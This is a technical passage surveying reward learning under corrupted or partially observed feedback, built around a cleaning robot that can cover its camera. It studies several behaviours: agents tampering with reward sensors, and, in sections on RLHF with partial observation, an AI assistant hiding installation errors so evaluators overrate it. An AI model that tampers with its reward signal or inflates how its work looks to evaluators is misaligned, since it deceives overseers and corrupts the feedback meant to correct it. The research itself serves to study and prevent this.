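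Restricting the robot to policies that never cover the camera would restore the claim, since the two rewards agree on all of them, but the restriction has to be strict. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates two theorems that Skalse, Howe and others proved in 2022 about unhackable pairs of rewards, where no change of policy raises one reward and lowers the other. If the robot can vary all its action probabilities even slightly, a pair is unhackable only if both rewards rank the available policies identically or one of the rewards gives them all the same value. With a finite list of policies, other unhackable pairs generally exist. On the low shelf, where the two rewards rank policies in opposite orders, any change in how often the robot covers the camera raises one reward and lowers the other.

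## What can be learned when the feedback itself passes through the sensor?

In the low-shelf room, a single judged run with a covered camera could separate the outcome reward from the sensor reward, because the person judging it knew that the floor was still dirty. If that person saw only the camera picture, the floor would look spotless and the run would get full marks. More runs would average out the errors of a noisy sensor, but the covered camera makes the same error every time, so more runs would only make the learner more confident in a wrong value.

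### True rewards and observed rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give each state s a true reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1, and a corruption function C_s that turns the true reward into the number the agent receives. The observed reward is

R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s)).

Where the sensor works, C_s leaves the number unchanged. In one of their examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. C_s turns every number into 1 there. The covered camera does the same in K.

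The agent knows neither the true reward function Ṙ nor the corruption function C. Everitt and colleagues measure its worst-case regret, which is its regret in undiscounted true reward over t steps in the possible world where that regret is largest. They prove that if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, the worst-case regret of any agent is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

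The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. The mirror world has the same states and dynamics, but its true reward is 1 − Ṙ(s) and its corruption function turns x into C_s(1 − x). An agent in the mirror world therefore receives

C_s(1 − (1 − Ṙ(s))) = C_s(Ṙ(s)),

the same number as in the original world. Every history is equally likely in both worlds, so the agent behaves identically in both, however clever its learning method. If it earns a true total of G in the original world, it earns t − G in the mirror world.

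Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy can earn in the original world. The highest total in the mirror world is then t − m. The agent's regret is M − G in the original and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. Since M − m is the largest regret any policy can have in the original world, choosing the original world to be the one where M − m is largest proves the theorem.

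The argument also works with discounting. In the mirror image of the low-shelf room, people want a dirty floor, and the readings in D and C are swapped. A policy worth v in the original room is worth 10 − v in the mirror room, so its regrets are 8.70 − v and v. A robot that always cleans has no regret in the original room and 8.70 in the mirror room. A robot can minimize its worst-case regret by tossing a coin at the start to choose between always cleaning and covering the camera, which gives a regret of 4.35 in both rooms.

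Everitt and colleagues don't find the theorem surprising, because if corruption can take any form, the readings carry no information about the true reward. Learning the true reward therefore requires an assumption about how the two are related. They assume that some states are safe and that at most q of the remaining, risky states are corrupt. They don't assume that the readings are nearly right, because that would rule out their own examples, in which a state with a high reading has a low true reward.

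An agent may fail to learn the true reward even under favourable conditions. "Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" constructs environments where the agent can reach any state and stay there, and where good states are plentiful, but two states may be corrupt. With ten risky states, an agent that maximises observed reward can lose 0.9 per step in the long run, when the most it could earn is 1. So can a Bayesian agent that treats the readings only as evidence about the true reward. After seeing all the readings, this agent settles on the state it considers best. But the same readings could come from a world where that state is the worst and the state with the lowest reading is the best. The agent would make the same choice in that world, and no reading would reveal the mistake.

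### Why an agent might test the camera

By the argument of Cohen and colleagues, the robot's data from a working camera fit both a floor model of its reward and a picture model. For this uncertainty to lead to tampering, several further assumptions have to hold:

- The agent is capable enough to think of the picture model.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty and recognises the value of finding out which model is right.
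- It has no strong initial bias towards the floor model.
- Testing the models costs little compared with what it might gain.

The low-shelf room shows how the last two interact. Let w be the probability the robot gives the picture model. With the values found earlier for this room, the robot covers the camera for good if w is above 0.87. If it could remove the cover in one step, it could cover the camera, check its reward, and go back to cleaning if the reward was 0. This plan is worth 10w + 7.04(1 − w), which beats the 8.70 from cleaning when w is above 0.56. But the reward it receives in K comes through the camera and is always 1, so the robot never removes the cover.

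Everitt and colleagues' Bayesian agent could interpret that 1 as a false reading. But its data would fit the picture model equally well, so its choice between the two would depend on its initial beliefs.

One objection is that an agent trained with rewards need not treat them as information about its goal. It might have fixed goals and use its observations only to learn how to achieve them. *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a Hear This Idea podcast interview, discusses this objection by asking whether reward is really the optimisation target. A defender of the argument can reply that it applies to any agent that revises its idea of success to fit the rewards it receives and then pursues success, whatever the agent's ultimate motive. But this reply doesn't show that training produces such agents.

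Others might accept the argument and design the agent differently. Cohen and colleagues discuss five ways to do this and have concerns about all of them. A myopic agent doesn't plan far enough ahead to benefit from tampering, and an imitator copies people instead of maximising a reward. Quantilisation makes the agent choose at random among fairly good actions instead of taking the best one. A risk-averse agent would give more weight to the possibility that covering the camera is worth nothing. The fifth approach is IRL, though Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent can misinterpret human behaviour too.

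### A missing reading instead of a false one

A camera that sent no number when covered would cause a different problem. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) describes agents whose reward always exists but isn't always visible. A separate process, the monitor, determines what the agent sees, and the agent's actions can affect the monitor. If a household robot spills water while its owner is out, it gets no negative feedback, but the spill is still bad. The robot shouldn't conclude that all behaviour is equally good when nobody is watching, or that it can avoid negative feedback by damaging the sensors.

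Some of these problems have no solution, because different reward functions would produce the same observations. In the extreme case, which *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls hopeless, any policy could be optimal, because each is optimal for some reward function that the agent can't distinguish from the true one. The paper's example is an agent that never sees a reward.

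The low-shelf room becomes hopeless in this sense if only the reward for K is invisible. If each step in K earned about 0.87, every policy starting from D would be worth 8.70, so the robot's observations don't rule out any policy as optimal. A pessimistic robot would still clean, because covering the camera might be worth nothing.

*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives an example in which pessimism can make an agent miss a larger reward. The agent can go right to a snake, up to some gold, or left to either a snake or a more valuable treasure. It can never observe what is on the left, so it takes the gold, even if the treasure is there. Pessimism helps the cleaning robot only when the reading is missing. If the reading were a false 1, the robot would treat the reward for K as known and have no reason for caution.

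### Feedback about one state from another

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state, so it has no readings from other states to check an inflated one against. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, in which an agent in state s receives a reading R̂_s(s′) of the reward of a randomly chosen state s′. For a sensor fault, they assume that whether a reading can be wrong depends on the state the agent is in when it receives the reading. For example, while the cleaning robot's camera is uncovered, a person could tell the robot how good it would be to have a dirty floor and a covered camera.

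Suppose that in each state the robot receives a rating of every state, and that it knows at most one state corrupts the ratings it receives there.

| Where the robot receives the rating | Rating of D | Rating of C | Rating of K |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| K | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The true reward for K must be 0, because if it were 1, both D and C would have to be corrupt. With ordinary feedback, the robot would see only the three numbers on the diagonal: 0 for D, 1 for C and 1 for K. If rewards are either 0 or 1 and at most one reading is false, four reward functions fit these numbers, including the outcome reward and the sensor reward.

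Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the whole true reward function in a finite expected time if it can get feedback about each state either from a safe state or from more than 2q different states. In the second case, the agent takes a majority vote, which is correct because at most q of the readings can be false. Their Bayesian agent's average regret per step then falls to zero. The theorem assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. The cleaning robot can't leave C or K, so it would need several runs to collect the data in the table.

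Stories, occasional careful evaluations by people and the actions of a supervisor all give an agent information about states it isn't in. But the assumption that corruption is limited fits broken sensors better than mistaken people. If a supervisor wrongly believes that K is good, the agent gets the same wrong rating of K wherever it is, and a majority vote confirms the error. Without some limit on corruption, the agent again can't tell whether all its sources are right or all are wrong in the same way.

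### Evaluators who see only the picture

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits a reward to people's comparisons of runs. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when those people see only part of what the system did. The return function G gives the total discounted reward of each run. An evaluator who sees an observation o has a belief B(s | o) about which run s produced it, and rates o at the average return under that belief, written (B·G)(o). The evaluator's comparisons follow the usual model of choices with mistakes, with these ratings in place of the true returns.

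Standard RLHF ignores the evaluator's limited view and therefore learns how good each run looks. Lang and colleagues prove that if each run produces a definite observation and standard RLHF leads to a policy that isn't truly optimal, that policy has at least one of two faults. One is deceptive inflation, where the policy looks better by making evaluators overestimate it more, for example by covering the camera. The other is overjustification, where the policy gives up true reward to keep evaluators from underestimating it.

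A learner could do better if it knew the evaluator's beliefs. When people see everything, their comparisons fix the return function up to an added constant. When they see only observations, a candidate return function G̃ fits all the comparisons if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c, with c a constant and G′ in ker B ∩ im Γ.

Γ maps a reward function to the returns of all possible runs, and im Γ is the set of return functions it can produce. The kernel ker B contains the return functions whose average under the evaluator's belief is zero for every observation. Adding one of these raises the returns of some runs and lowers those of others, but the changes cancel in the evaluator's ratings. S′-redistribution also keeps averages fixed, but its weights come from the dynamics rather than the evaluator's beliefs. Unlike potential shaping, the change G′ can alter which policies are optimal.

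The low-shelf room shows how the beliefs determine the ambiguity. Take runs of two moves from D, and set the reward for D at 0. Suppose that whenever the picture turns clean, the evaluator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the robot covered the camera. The feedback then fixes only

0.9 × (reward for C) + 0.1 × (reward for K) = 0.9.

The outcome reward satisfies this equation, but so does a reward of 0 for C and 9 for K. More comparisons don't help, because they all give the same equation.

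Now suppose the evaluator is more suspicious of a picture that turns clean late, and thinks the chance of a covered camera is 10 per cent after the first move but 30 per cent after the second. This gives a second equation:

0.7 × (reward for C) + 0.3 × (reward for K) = 0.7.

Only rewards of 1 for C and 0 for K satisfy both. This removes the ambiguity, even though the evaluator can never tell from any single run whether the camera is covered.

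The learner has to know these percentages. If it assumed 5 per cent instead of 30, it would infer rewards of 0.5 for C and 4.5 for K, and the robot would cover the camera. Lang and colleagues prove that when no ambiguity remains, small enough errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. The guarantee weakens when the evaluator's beliefs come close to leaving an ambiguity, as they would here if the two percentages were nearly equal.

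### Two installations and an experiment

In Lang and colleagues' examples, an AI assistant installs software and an evaluator reads a log. In the first, the assistant installs a graphics driver. It can then stop, or install CUDA, a toolkit for computing on graphics cards, with error messages either visible or hidden. If CUDA installs successfully, the log looks the same whether error messages were visible or hidden, so the feedback determines only a weighted average of the rewards for the two kinds of success. A candidate reward function can assign an arbitrarily high value to success with messages hidden, as long as it lowers the value of success with messages visible enough to keep the average the same. This ambiguity can lead the assistant to hide its failures.

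In the second example, the assistant installs Python and can then install NumPy, a package for numerical work. The default setting prints nothing if the installation succeeds, so a silent log could mean that the assistant installed NumPy or that it stopped after Python. The evaluator recognises every other run, which is enough to remove the ambiguity in three steps:

1. Comparing a run in which the assistant does nothing with one in which it tries to install NumPy without Python, and fails, shows how a failure compares with an idle step.
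2. The return of a run in which it installs Python and then fails to install NumPy, corrected for that difference, gives the return of installing Python and stopping.
3. The rating of a silent log is an average of that return and the return of a silent success. The learner knows the weights, so it can work out the return of the silent success.

In the experiment, a simulated evaluator compared all 28 pairs of runs in each task. Lang and colleagues fitted one reward function with standard RLHF and another with a method that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs.

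| Second package | Chance that installation succeeds | Evaluator's belief after a silent log | Choice under standard RLHF | Choice when the learner models the beliefs | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 0.5 | 0.5 that the assistant hid a failure | Install, errors hidden | Install, errors hidden | Install, errors visible |
| CUDA | 0.1 | 0.9 that the assistant hid a failure | Install, errors visible | Stop | Stop |
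| NumPy | 0.5 | 0.9 that the assistant installed it | Stop | Install, default log | Install, default log |
| NumPy | 0.5 | 0.1 that the assistant installed it | Install, detailed log | Install, default log | Install, default log |

Standard RLHF never led to the best choice, and the other method did so in three of the four cases. It failed in a CUDA task, where the theorem predicts that an ambiguity remains. The theorem predicts the same for the second CUDA task, and Lang and colleagues attribute the method's success there to luck. The experiment tests the method under ideal conditions, because the learner had the evaluator's exact beliefs and choice probabilities.

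### Modelling what evaluators notice

Lang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has beliefs about every detail of what happened in a complex environment. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) instead assumes that people think in terms of features, such as whether a program is simple. Let λ be the list of a run's true feature strengths, ε the list of strengths the evaluator believes it has, and R the list of rewards per unit of each feature. The run's true return is λ·R, but the evaluator rates it at ε·R. Changing R therefore doesn't affect the feedback if ε·R stays the same for every observation. The ambiguity about the true return vanishes if every possible run's λ is a weighted sum of the evaluator's lists ε.

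In one example, an evaluator judges four pieces of code on security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One piece contains a vulnerability that the evaluator misses. The evaluator therefore believes that none of the four has a vulnerability, so the ratings are compatible with any reward for vulnerabilities, including a positive one. Adding a fifth piece with a vulnerability that the evaluator notices removes the ambiguity, even though the evaluator still misses the first one.

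This works only if the learner knows which vulnerability the evaluator missed. Suppose the learner had only the original four ratings and wrongly assumed that the evaluator had noticed the vulnerability. The evaluator would have rated the code no lower than the same code without a vulnerability, so the learner would infer that vulnerabilities don't matter.

Since nobody has a complete list of the features people use, Lang and Forré also ask whether an approximate model of the evaluator can be enough. They prove that a broader model leads to the correct return function if it meets two conditions. It must allow every combination of true returns and ratings that the correct model allows, and it must leave no ambiguity of its own. Broadening the model helps meet the first condition but can make the second harder to meet, because a model that allows for more kinds of evaluator leaves at least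 as much ambiguity as the correct one. Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, which may contain the features people care about in a form that a linear map can extract. They call the proposal preliminary and leave testing it to future work.

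## Which combinations of environments make a learned reward transfer?

Moving the camera to the low shelf made the ambiguity between the outcome reward and the sensor reward harmful. The same move can remove the ambiguity if the observer also sees how the demonstrating robot behaves afterwards. If the robot keeps cleaning when it could cover the camera, its behavior is evidence for the outcome reward that no run in the old room could provide.

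*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) and *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studied a learner that watches an expert pursue the same reward in several environments. Most earlier work used data from one fixed environment and aimed to reproduce the behaviour seen there. The main result, as summarised in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022), is that a learner choosing the environments interactively ends up with a reward that differs from the true one only by a harmless constant.

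### The rank condition

Cao and colleagues asked when two given environments are enough. Suppose two soft-optimal agents have the same reward r(s, a), but act in environments with different transition matrices T¹ and T². The formula for all rewards that fit a soft-optimal policy applies to each agent, so for every action a

r(·, a) = λ log π¹(a | ·) + (I − γ₁T¹ₐ)v¹ = λ log π²(a | ·) + (I − γ₂T²ₐ)v².

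The observer knows both policies but neither value function. With |S| states and |A| actions, this gives |S||A| linear equations for the 2|S| unknown numbers in v¹ and v². The equations can never determine all of them, because adding a constant to the reward raises the values in both environments and leaves the behaviour alone. Rolland and colleagues proved that the constant is the only thing left open if and only if the matrix with the rows

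[I − γ₁T¹ₐ, I − γ₂T²ₐ], stacked over all actions a,

has rank 2|S| − 1. The rank is the number of equations that aren't combinations of the others. Cao and colleagues had stated an equivalent condition in terms of all possible pairs of value functions, which is harder to check.

Most pairs of unrelated environments pass the rank test. Rolland and colleagues generated random environments with 18 states and five actions, and the rank was 35, as required, in all 100 trials. Two versions of a 100-state grid also passed, although they differed only in how often the agent's moves went astray. The two "experts" can be one agent whose environment changes over time, as long as it adapts to the change.

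The agents may also share an environment and differ only in their discounts. The observer can then identify the reward up to a constant if the differences between the actions' transition matrices, stacked together, have rank |S| − 1. In the room with the unreachable camera, |S| − 1 is 2, but the rank is 1 because "clean" and "cover" differ only in D. The observer can't learn anything about the reward for K, whatever the discounts, because neither agent can affect whether the room is in K.

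Watching agents with two discounts does help the reward transfer to other discounts, though. Rolland and colleagues show that if one action's transition matrix commutes with all the others, any reward that fits both agents gives the right policy at every other discount. "Cover" does nothing in this room, so its matrix is the identity, which commutes with everything. The observer would therefore no longer infer a shaped reward that makes a robot with a discount of 0.8 leave the floor dirty.

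### The camera in two rooms

The observer now watches one soft-optimal robot in the room with the unreachable camera and another in the room with the low shelf. Both robots have the same reward on states and actions. Changing the values v in the first room, or w in the second, does not affect how well the inferred reward fits that room's robot, but it changes the inferred reward as follows.

| State and action | Change that fits the first room | Change that fits the low-shelf room |
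|---|---|---|
| D, "clean" | 0.46v(D) − 0.36v(C) | 0.46w(D) − 0.36w(C) |
| D, "cover" | 0.1v(D) | w(D) − 0.9w(K) |
| C, either action | 0.1v(C) | 0.1w(C) |
| K, either action | 0.1v(K) | 0.1w(K) |

A change fits both robots only if the two columns agree. The rows for C, K and "clean" force v and w to be the same, and the row for "cover" then requires D and K to have the same value. This leaves two numbers free, the value of C and the shared value of D and K. The rank is therefore 6 − 2 = 4, which is less than the 5 the condition requires.

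The pair of rooms fails the test but still separates the outcome reward from the sensor reward. The sensor reward's extra 1 for each step in K fits the first room, with v(K) = 10 and v(D) = 0. The low-shelf room would require v(K) and v(D) to be equal, so the extra reward cannot fit both rooms. With λ = 1, a robot with the outcome reward cleans more than 99.9 per cent of the time in the low-shelf room, while one with the sensor reward cleans about 45 per cent of the time.

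Observing the low-shelf robot alone could have separated these two rewards, but observing the robot in the first room rules out different mistakes. Suppose a candidate reward adds 9 for every attempt to cover the camera and subtracts 1 for every step in K. On the low shelf, the gain of 9 and the later losses cancel, so the candidate fits that robot's behaviour perfectly. In the first room, where the camera is out of reach, "cover" earns 9 at every step and never leads to K, so a robot optimising this reward would reach for the camera forever. The robot there doesn't do this, so the candidate is excluded.

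### Transfer without full identification

Rolland and colleagues also give an exact condition for a less ambitious goal. An observer may only want a reward that works in one particular new environment. Every reward that fits the two observed agents leads to the right soft-optimal policy there if and only if

rank(first two environments) = rank(all three environments) − |S|.

A third expert in the new environment would add no information about the reward. The rank for three environments comes from a larger matrix that also compares the first expert with the third.

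The two camera rooms meet this condition for every room in which "cover" works with some probability e, from 0 to 1. Any change that fits both observed robots gives D and K the same value, so it doesn't matter which of them "cover" leads to. The calculation for all three rooms gives a rank of 7, and 7 − 3 = 4. An observer who has seen the camera out of reach and fully within reach can therefore build robots for all the rooms in between.

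The value of C is still undetermined, which matters if the brush wears out. One reward that fits both robots gives −3.2 for each attempt at cleaning, 2 for each step with a clean floor and 0 for everything else. When cleaning works 40 per cent of the time, the high penalty for attempts and the high reward for a clean floor balance out, and cleaning is worth 8.70 as before. When it works only 10 per cent of the time, always cleaning is worth −7.37, so a robot that maximises this reward stops cleaning. Under the outcome reward on whole transitions, it should keep cleaning, which is worth 5.26.

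A third expert with a worn brush would make the reward identifiable up to a constant. Two rooms of this kind could never be enough, because the robot's choice has no effect in C or K, which leaves the matrix with only four distinct rows.

These calculations assume that an action earns the same reward whatever state follows. If the reward depends on the whole transition, several environments can still determine it, but the number needed depends on how many next states an action can lead to. "Cover" can lead only to D or K, so one room where it always fails and one where it always works determine the reward for both transitions, up to shaping. For an action with ten possible next states, the two linear equations behind the impossibility theorem become one equation per observed environment plus one for the new environment. Unless the new environment's transition probabilities are a weighted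 sum of those already observed, the candidate rewards that fit the observations include one for every possible average reward in the new environment. Ruling this out for every new environment takes ten sets of probabilities, none a weighted sum of the others.

### When two environments are nearly alike

In 2023, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour studied sets of environments in which every transition probability can vary slightly and independently. They proved that a learned reward is guaranteed to work exactly throughout such a set if and only if it is fully identified, meaning the observer knows it up to a constant. Less information was enough for the rooms with different values of e because only one probability changes between them.

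The rank condition also assumes perfect knowledge of the experts' policies. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) use a two-state example to show that the condition can be badly misleading when the observer has only a finite number of demonstrations. The true reward is 1 in the good state and 0 in the bad one, and the discount factor is 0.9. In the first environment, the next state is bad with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does. In the second, this probability is 0.25, except that one action in the bad state raises it by a small amount β.

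Suppose the observer infers the opposite reward, −1 in the good state and 0 in the bad one. This fits the first expert perfectly, because that expert's choices have no consequences. It nearly fits the second, whose choices matter only by β. The rank is 3 for every β above zero, as the condition requires, so perfect data would exclude the opposite reward. But as β shrinks, the observer needs more demonstrations to detect the slight mismatch.

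In a new environment, the agent can choose between staying in the bad state and moving to the good one, which it then never leaves. An agent with the opposite reward mostly stays in the bad state. It loses 4.81 out of a possible 16.2 by the true reward, counting entropy bonuses and averaging over the two starting states. (The paper's formula for this environment puts the choice in the good state instead, which would give a loss of only about 1.1, so the formula seems to contain a slip.)

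The paper therefore replaces the yes-or-no test with a measure of the angle between two regions, one for each environment. In each environment, the expert's behaviour confines the reward to a flat region parallel to that environment's space of shaping terms, and limited data make the region thicker. The two regions overlap little if they cross at a wide angle, but if they are almost parallel, the overlap is long and may contain both the true reward and its opposite.

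Principal angles extend the angle between two planes to spaces of any dimension. The smallest one between two environments' shaping spaces is always zero, since both contain the constants. The next smallest, θ₂, is above zero exactly when the rank condition holds. If both experts are within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, the loss in any new environment is at most

ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ₂/2)),

where η and σ depend on the problem. For small angles, halving the angle makes the bound four times as large.

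The constants are also large. With a discount of 0.9, λ = 1 and rewards no larger than 1, the bound for soft-optimal experts contains the factor e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the guarantee is useful only if the experts are extremely close to optimal under the learned reward, and they leave open whether better constants are possible.

In the experiment, the learned reward transferred better when the angle between the environments was wider, as predicted. Two experts moved around a grid, one with a "North" wind and the other with an "East" wind. Stronger winds widened the angle and made the learned reward work better both with a South wind and in a windless grid where the actions had swapped meanings.

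For the two camera rooms, θ₂ is zero, so the theorem gives no guarantee. Yet a few demonstrations are enough to distinguish a robot that cleans 45 per cent of the time from one that almost always cleans. The angle measures the worst remaining confusion between any two rewards, which here concerns the value of a clean floor, not the camera.

### One expert and a small change

Wide angles help when an observer has two experts. With only one, the observer wants the new environment to be as similar as possible to the old one. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that with perfect data from a single soft-optimal expert, the loss in a new environment is at most

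(2/η) · B² · sin²θ_max,

where B is the largest distance between two candidate rewards and θ_max is the largest principal angle between the environments. This angle shrinks at least in proportion to the change in the transition probabilities, so the bound shrinks with the square of the change.

The camera example behaves this way. Suppose an observer mistakes the outcome reward for the sensor reward in the first room and gives the stored numbers to a soft-optimal robot with λ = 1. If covering works one time in twenty, the robot loses about 0.06, including the entropy bonuses. If it works one time in ten, the robot loses about 0.22, nearly four times as much.

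This doesn't contradict the theorems showing that an arbitrarily small change in the dynamics can ruin a learned reward, because the rewards in those theorems depend on whole transitions and can be arbitrarily large. The bound here becomes infinite if B does.

Even rewards on states and actions need a size limit, because a candidate that gives 100 for every step in K also fits the first room. The guarantee is also only that the loss will be small. According to the 2023 result, observing one expert can't guarantee zero loss in all nearby environments unless the observer restricts the possible rewards further.

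The proof requires every policy to visit every state with some minimum probability. In the first room, some runs would therefore have to start with the camera already covered.

### Cameras that fail by themselves

Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state contains an exogenous variable, an observer can't identify the reward up to a constant, no matter how many experts it watches in different environments. An exogenous variable is a part of the state, such as the weather, that may affect the rest of the state but isn't affected by it or by the agent's actions.

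Adding 5 to every reward on rainy days and nothing on dry ones raises every policy's average reward by the same amount, because no policy can change the weather. Soft-optimal agents therefore behave as before. This is true even if the probability of rain differs between environments, so the observer can never learn whether the agent likes rain.

Suppose the camera hangs out of reach but sometimes jams and goes on showing a spotless floor. The state now consists of the floor and the camera, and the camera's part is exogenous. Jams can separate the outcome reward from the sensor reward, because cleaning during a jam has a different value under each. If a jam is permanent, a soft-optimal robot with the outcome reward still cleans a dirty floor about 77 per cent of the time. With the sensor reward, every later picture earns 1 whatever the robot does, so it cleans half the time. If someone will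 eventually repair the camera, a robot with the sensor reward has some reason to clean before the repair, so the difference is smaller. A perfectly optimal robot would clean during a temporary jam under either reward, so its behaviour would not distinguish them.

Even if the robot passes this test, we don't know whether its reward depends on the jam itself. The reward could be the outcome reward plus b for every step when the camera doesn't work. As long as jams happen by themselves, the added term doesn't change the robot's behaviour in any room, whatever the value of b. But when the camera is on the low shelf, the robot can cover it. Covering it is worth 10b and cleaning is worth 8.70, so the robot covers the camera if b is above 0.87. A long record of good behaviour during accidental failures can't rule this out, because the robot never had the chance to cause a failure.

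The leftover ambiguity is harmless as long as the variable stays exogenous. Rolland and colleagues tested this in a grid with 400 states, where the wind pushes the agent an extra step. Each additional expert with a different wind pattern, up to the fourth, revealed more about the reward, and further experts added nothing. The reward was still not identified, but the learned reward produced the right policy for any other wind pattern. They conjecture that the number of experts needed depends on how many directions the wind can blow in.

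The same result held in a standard economic model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies randomly. The rank was 552 instead of the required 799. Even so, observing two firms whose productivity shocks had standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04 was enough to predict the behaviour of a third firm whose shocks had a standard deviation of 0.6. An economist can therefore forecast how firms will respond to larger shocks without knowing how much they value high productivity. The forecast would no longer be reliable if firms could influence the shocks.

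### Choosing which environments to observe

Demonstrations are often hard to collect, even when the environment is easy to change. A robotics laboratory, for example, can easily move an object or alter its weight, but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing environments from a fixed list. The method first cycles through the list to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly picks the environment where a demonstration would add the most information to what the learner already has.

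The method measures information by how much the optimal policy would change if the reward changed slightly in a given direction. If the policy wouldn't change at all, as with potential shaping, no number of demonstrations in that environment can reveal anything about that direction.

Villin and colleagues prove that after the warm-up, the loss in the worst environment on the list shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. The rate depends on how many independent directions of the reward the list can reveal, not on the number of environments. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert is soft-optimal with a known λ.

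For an environment that isn't on the list, the bound has a second term, which covers directions that no listed environment reveals. More demonstrations don't reduce this term. If the camera is out of reach in every room on the list, the reward for K is one of these directions, so choosing carefully among those rooms doesn't reduce the term either.

In one experiment, Villin and colleagues let the learner choose from a list of ten random environments, each with 20 states and five actions. After 100 demonstrations, they tested every method in 1,000 new environments. In the "evenly diverse" lists, a reward learned in one environment transferred poorly to each of the others. In the "unevenly diverse" lists, only some environments resembled each other. The table gives the loss in the worst new environment, multiplied by 100.

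| Method | Evenly diverse list | Unevenly diverse list |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice without a warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Cycling through all ten environments | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying the policy from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

When the list of environments was evenly diverse, using several mattered much more than choosing them well. Choosing well made a larger difference when some environments on the list were redundant. With demonstrations from only one environment, IRL did worse than copying the expert's policy on both kinds of list. The same can happen in the low-shelf room.

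The version without a warm-up did best, although the guarantee doesn't cover it. It also did best on a list of 100 mazes, where it needed only 20 demonstrations to match the result of cycling through the list with 100. The method often chose mazes where walls blocked every goal. A soft-optimal expert in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that it has no preference among the places it can reach. An environment can therefore be informative even when the expert can't do the task there. All these environments were small enough for exact calculation, and Villin and colleagues leave larger ones to future work.

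### Teaching a reward across environments

In machine teaching, a teacher who already knows the reward chooses evidence that lets a learner infer it. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to several environments and four kinds of feedback. The teacher can demonstrate a task, compare two runs, correct a run or press an emergency stop.

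They also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Let w be the list of weights and Φ(ξ) the discounted total of each feature in run ξ. If the teacher makes no mistakes, preferring run ξ⁺ to run ξ⁻ tells the learner that

w · [Φ(ξ⁺) − Φ(ξ⁻)] ≥ 0.

Each piece of feedback adds one or more inequalities of this form, and an environment can supply only the inequalities that its possible runs produce. Larian and colleagues prove that if a second environment has runs that differ in a direction not available in the first, some wrong reward fits all possible feedback from the first environment but not all possible feedback from the second. For example, no feedback on runs from D in the first camera room constrains the weight of a covered camera, but a comparison in the low-shelf room can.

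The teaching method first lists every inequality that feedback in the training environments could provide. It then picks the environment that adds the most inequalities not yet covered, and repeats this until the chosen environments cover the whole list. It then picks pieces of feedback within those environments in the same way. The comparison method spreads the same number of queries at random.

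Larian and colleagues tested both methods on six-by-six grids and on a game in which an agent has to reach a goal without stepping in lava. They generated 50 layouts for each, kept ten for testing and repeated the experiment ten times. With the teaching method, the learned reward had no regret on the new grids and almost none on the new lava layouts, whichever kind of feedback the teacher used. Random queries left more regret in every case. The teaching method needed four to seven environments on average for the grids and five to twelve for the lava game, where demonstrations needed the fewest and emergency stops the most.

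The teacher in these experiments knows the true reward, makes no errors and knows how every training environment works. The same generator produced the training and test layouts. If it had produced 50 rooms with the camera out of reach, a robot with the sensor reward would have passed the test with no regret.

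## Can assumptions about the reward replace varied environments?

An observer with only one environment can still narrow down the reward by assuming something about its form, such as that it depends only on the state or that it is a weighted sum of a few known features. If several rewards still fit the data, the observer needs a rule for acting without knowing which one is true.

### Rewards that depend on the state alone

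A state-only reward r(s) gives the same amount for every step that begins in state s, whatever the agent does. The outcome reward and the sensor reward instead give 1 on arrival, but they differ from state-only rewards only by potential shaping. The outcome reward is equivalent to a reward of 1/0.9, or about 1.11, for each step that begins in C, and the sensor reward is equivalent to the same amount for each step that begins in C or K.

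In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) proved that state-only rewards can transfer. Suppose the true reward depends only on the state, and IRL finds a state-only reward that explains a soft-optimal agent in one environment. If that environment is decomposable, the learned reward gives the right behaviour under all dynamics. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state, and an environment is decomposable if chains of links connect all its states.

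The proof starts from two state-only rewards, r and r′, that explain the same policy. Some function f must then satisfy

r′(s) = r(s) + γ Σ τ(s′ | s, a) f(s′) − f(s)

for every action a. Neither reward depends on a, so the average of f over the next states must be the same for every action. Fu and colleagues conclude that f has the same value in all the states that can follow s. The chains of links then make f the same everywhere, so r′ is r plus a constant.

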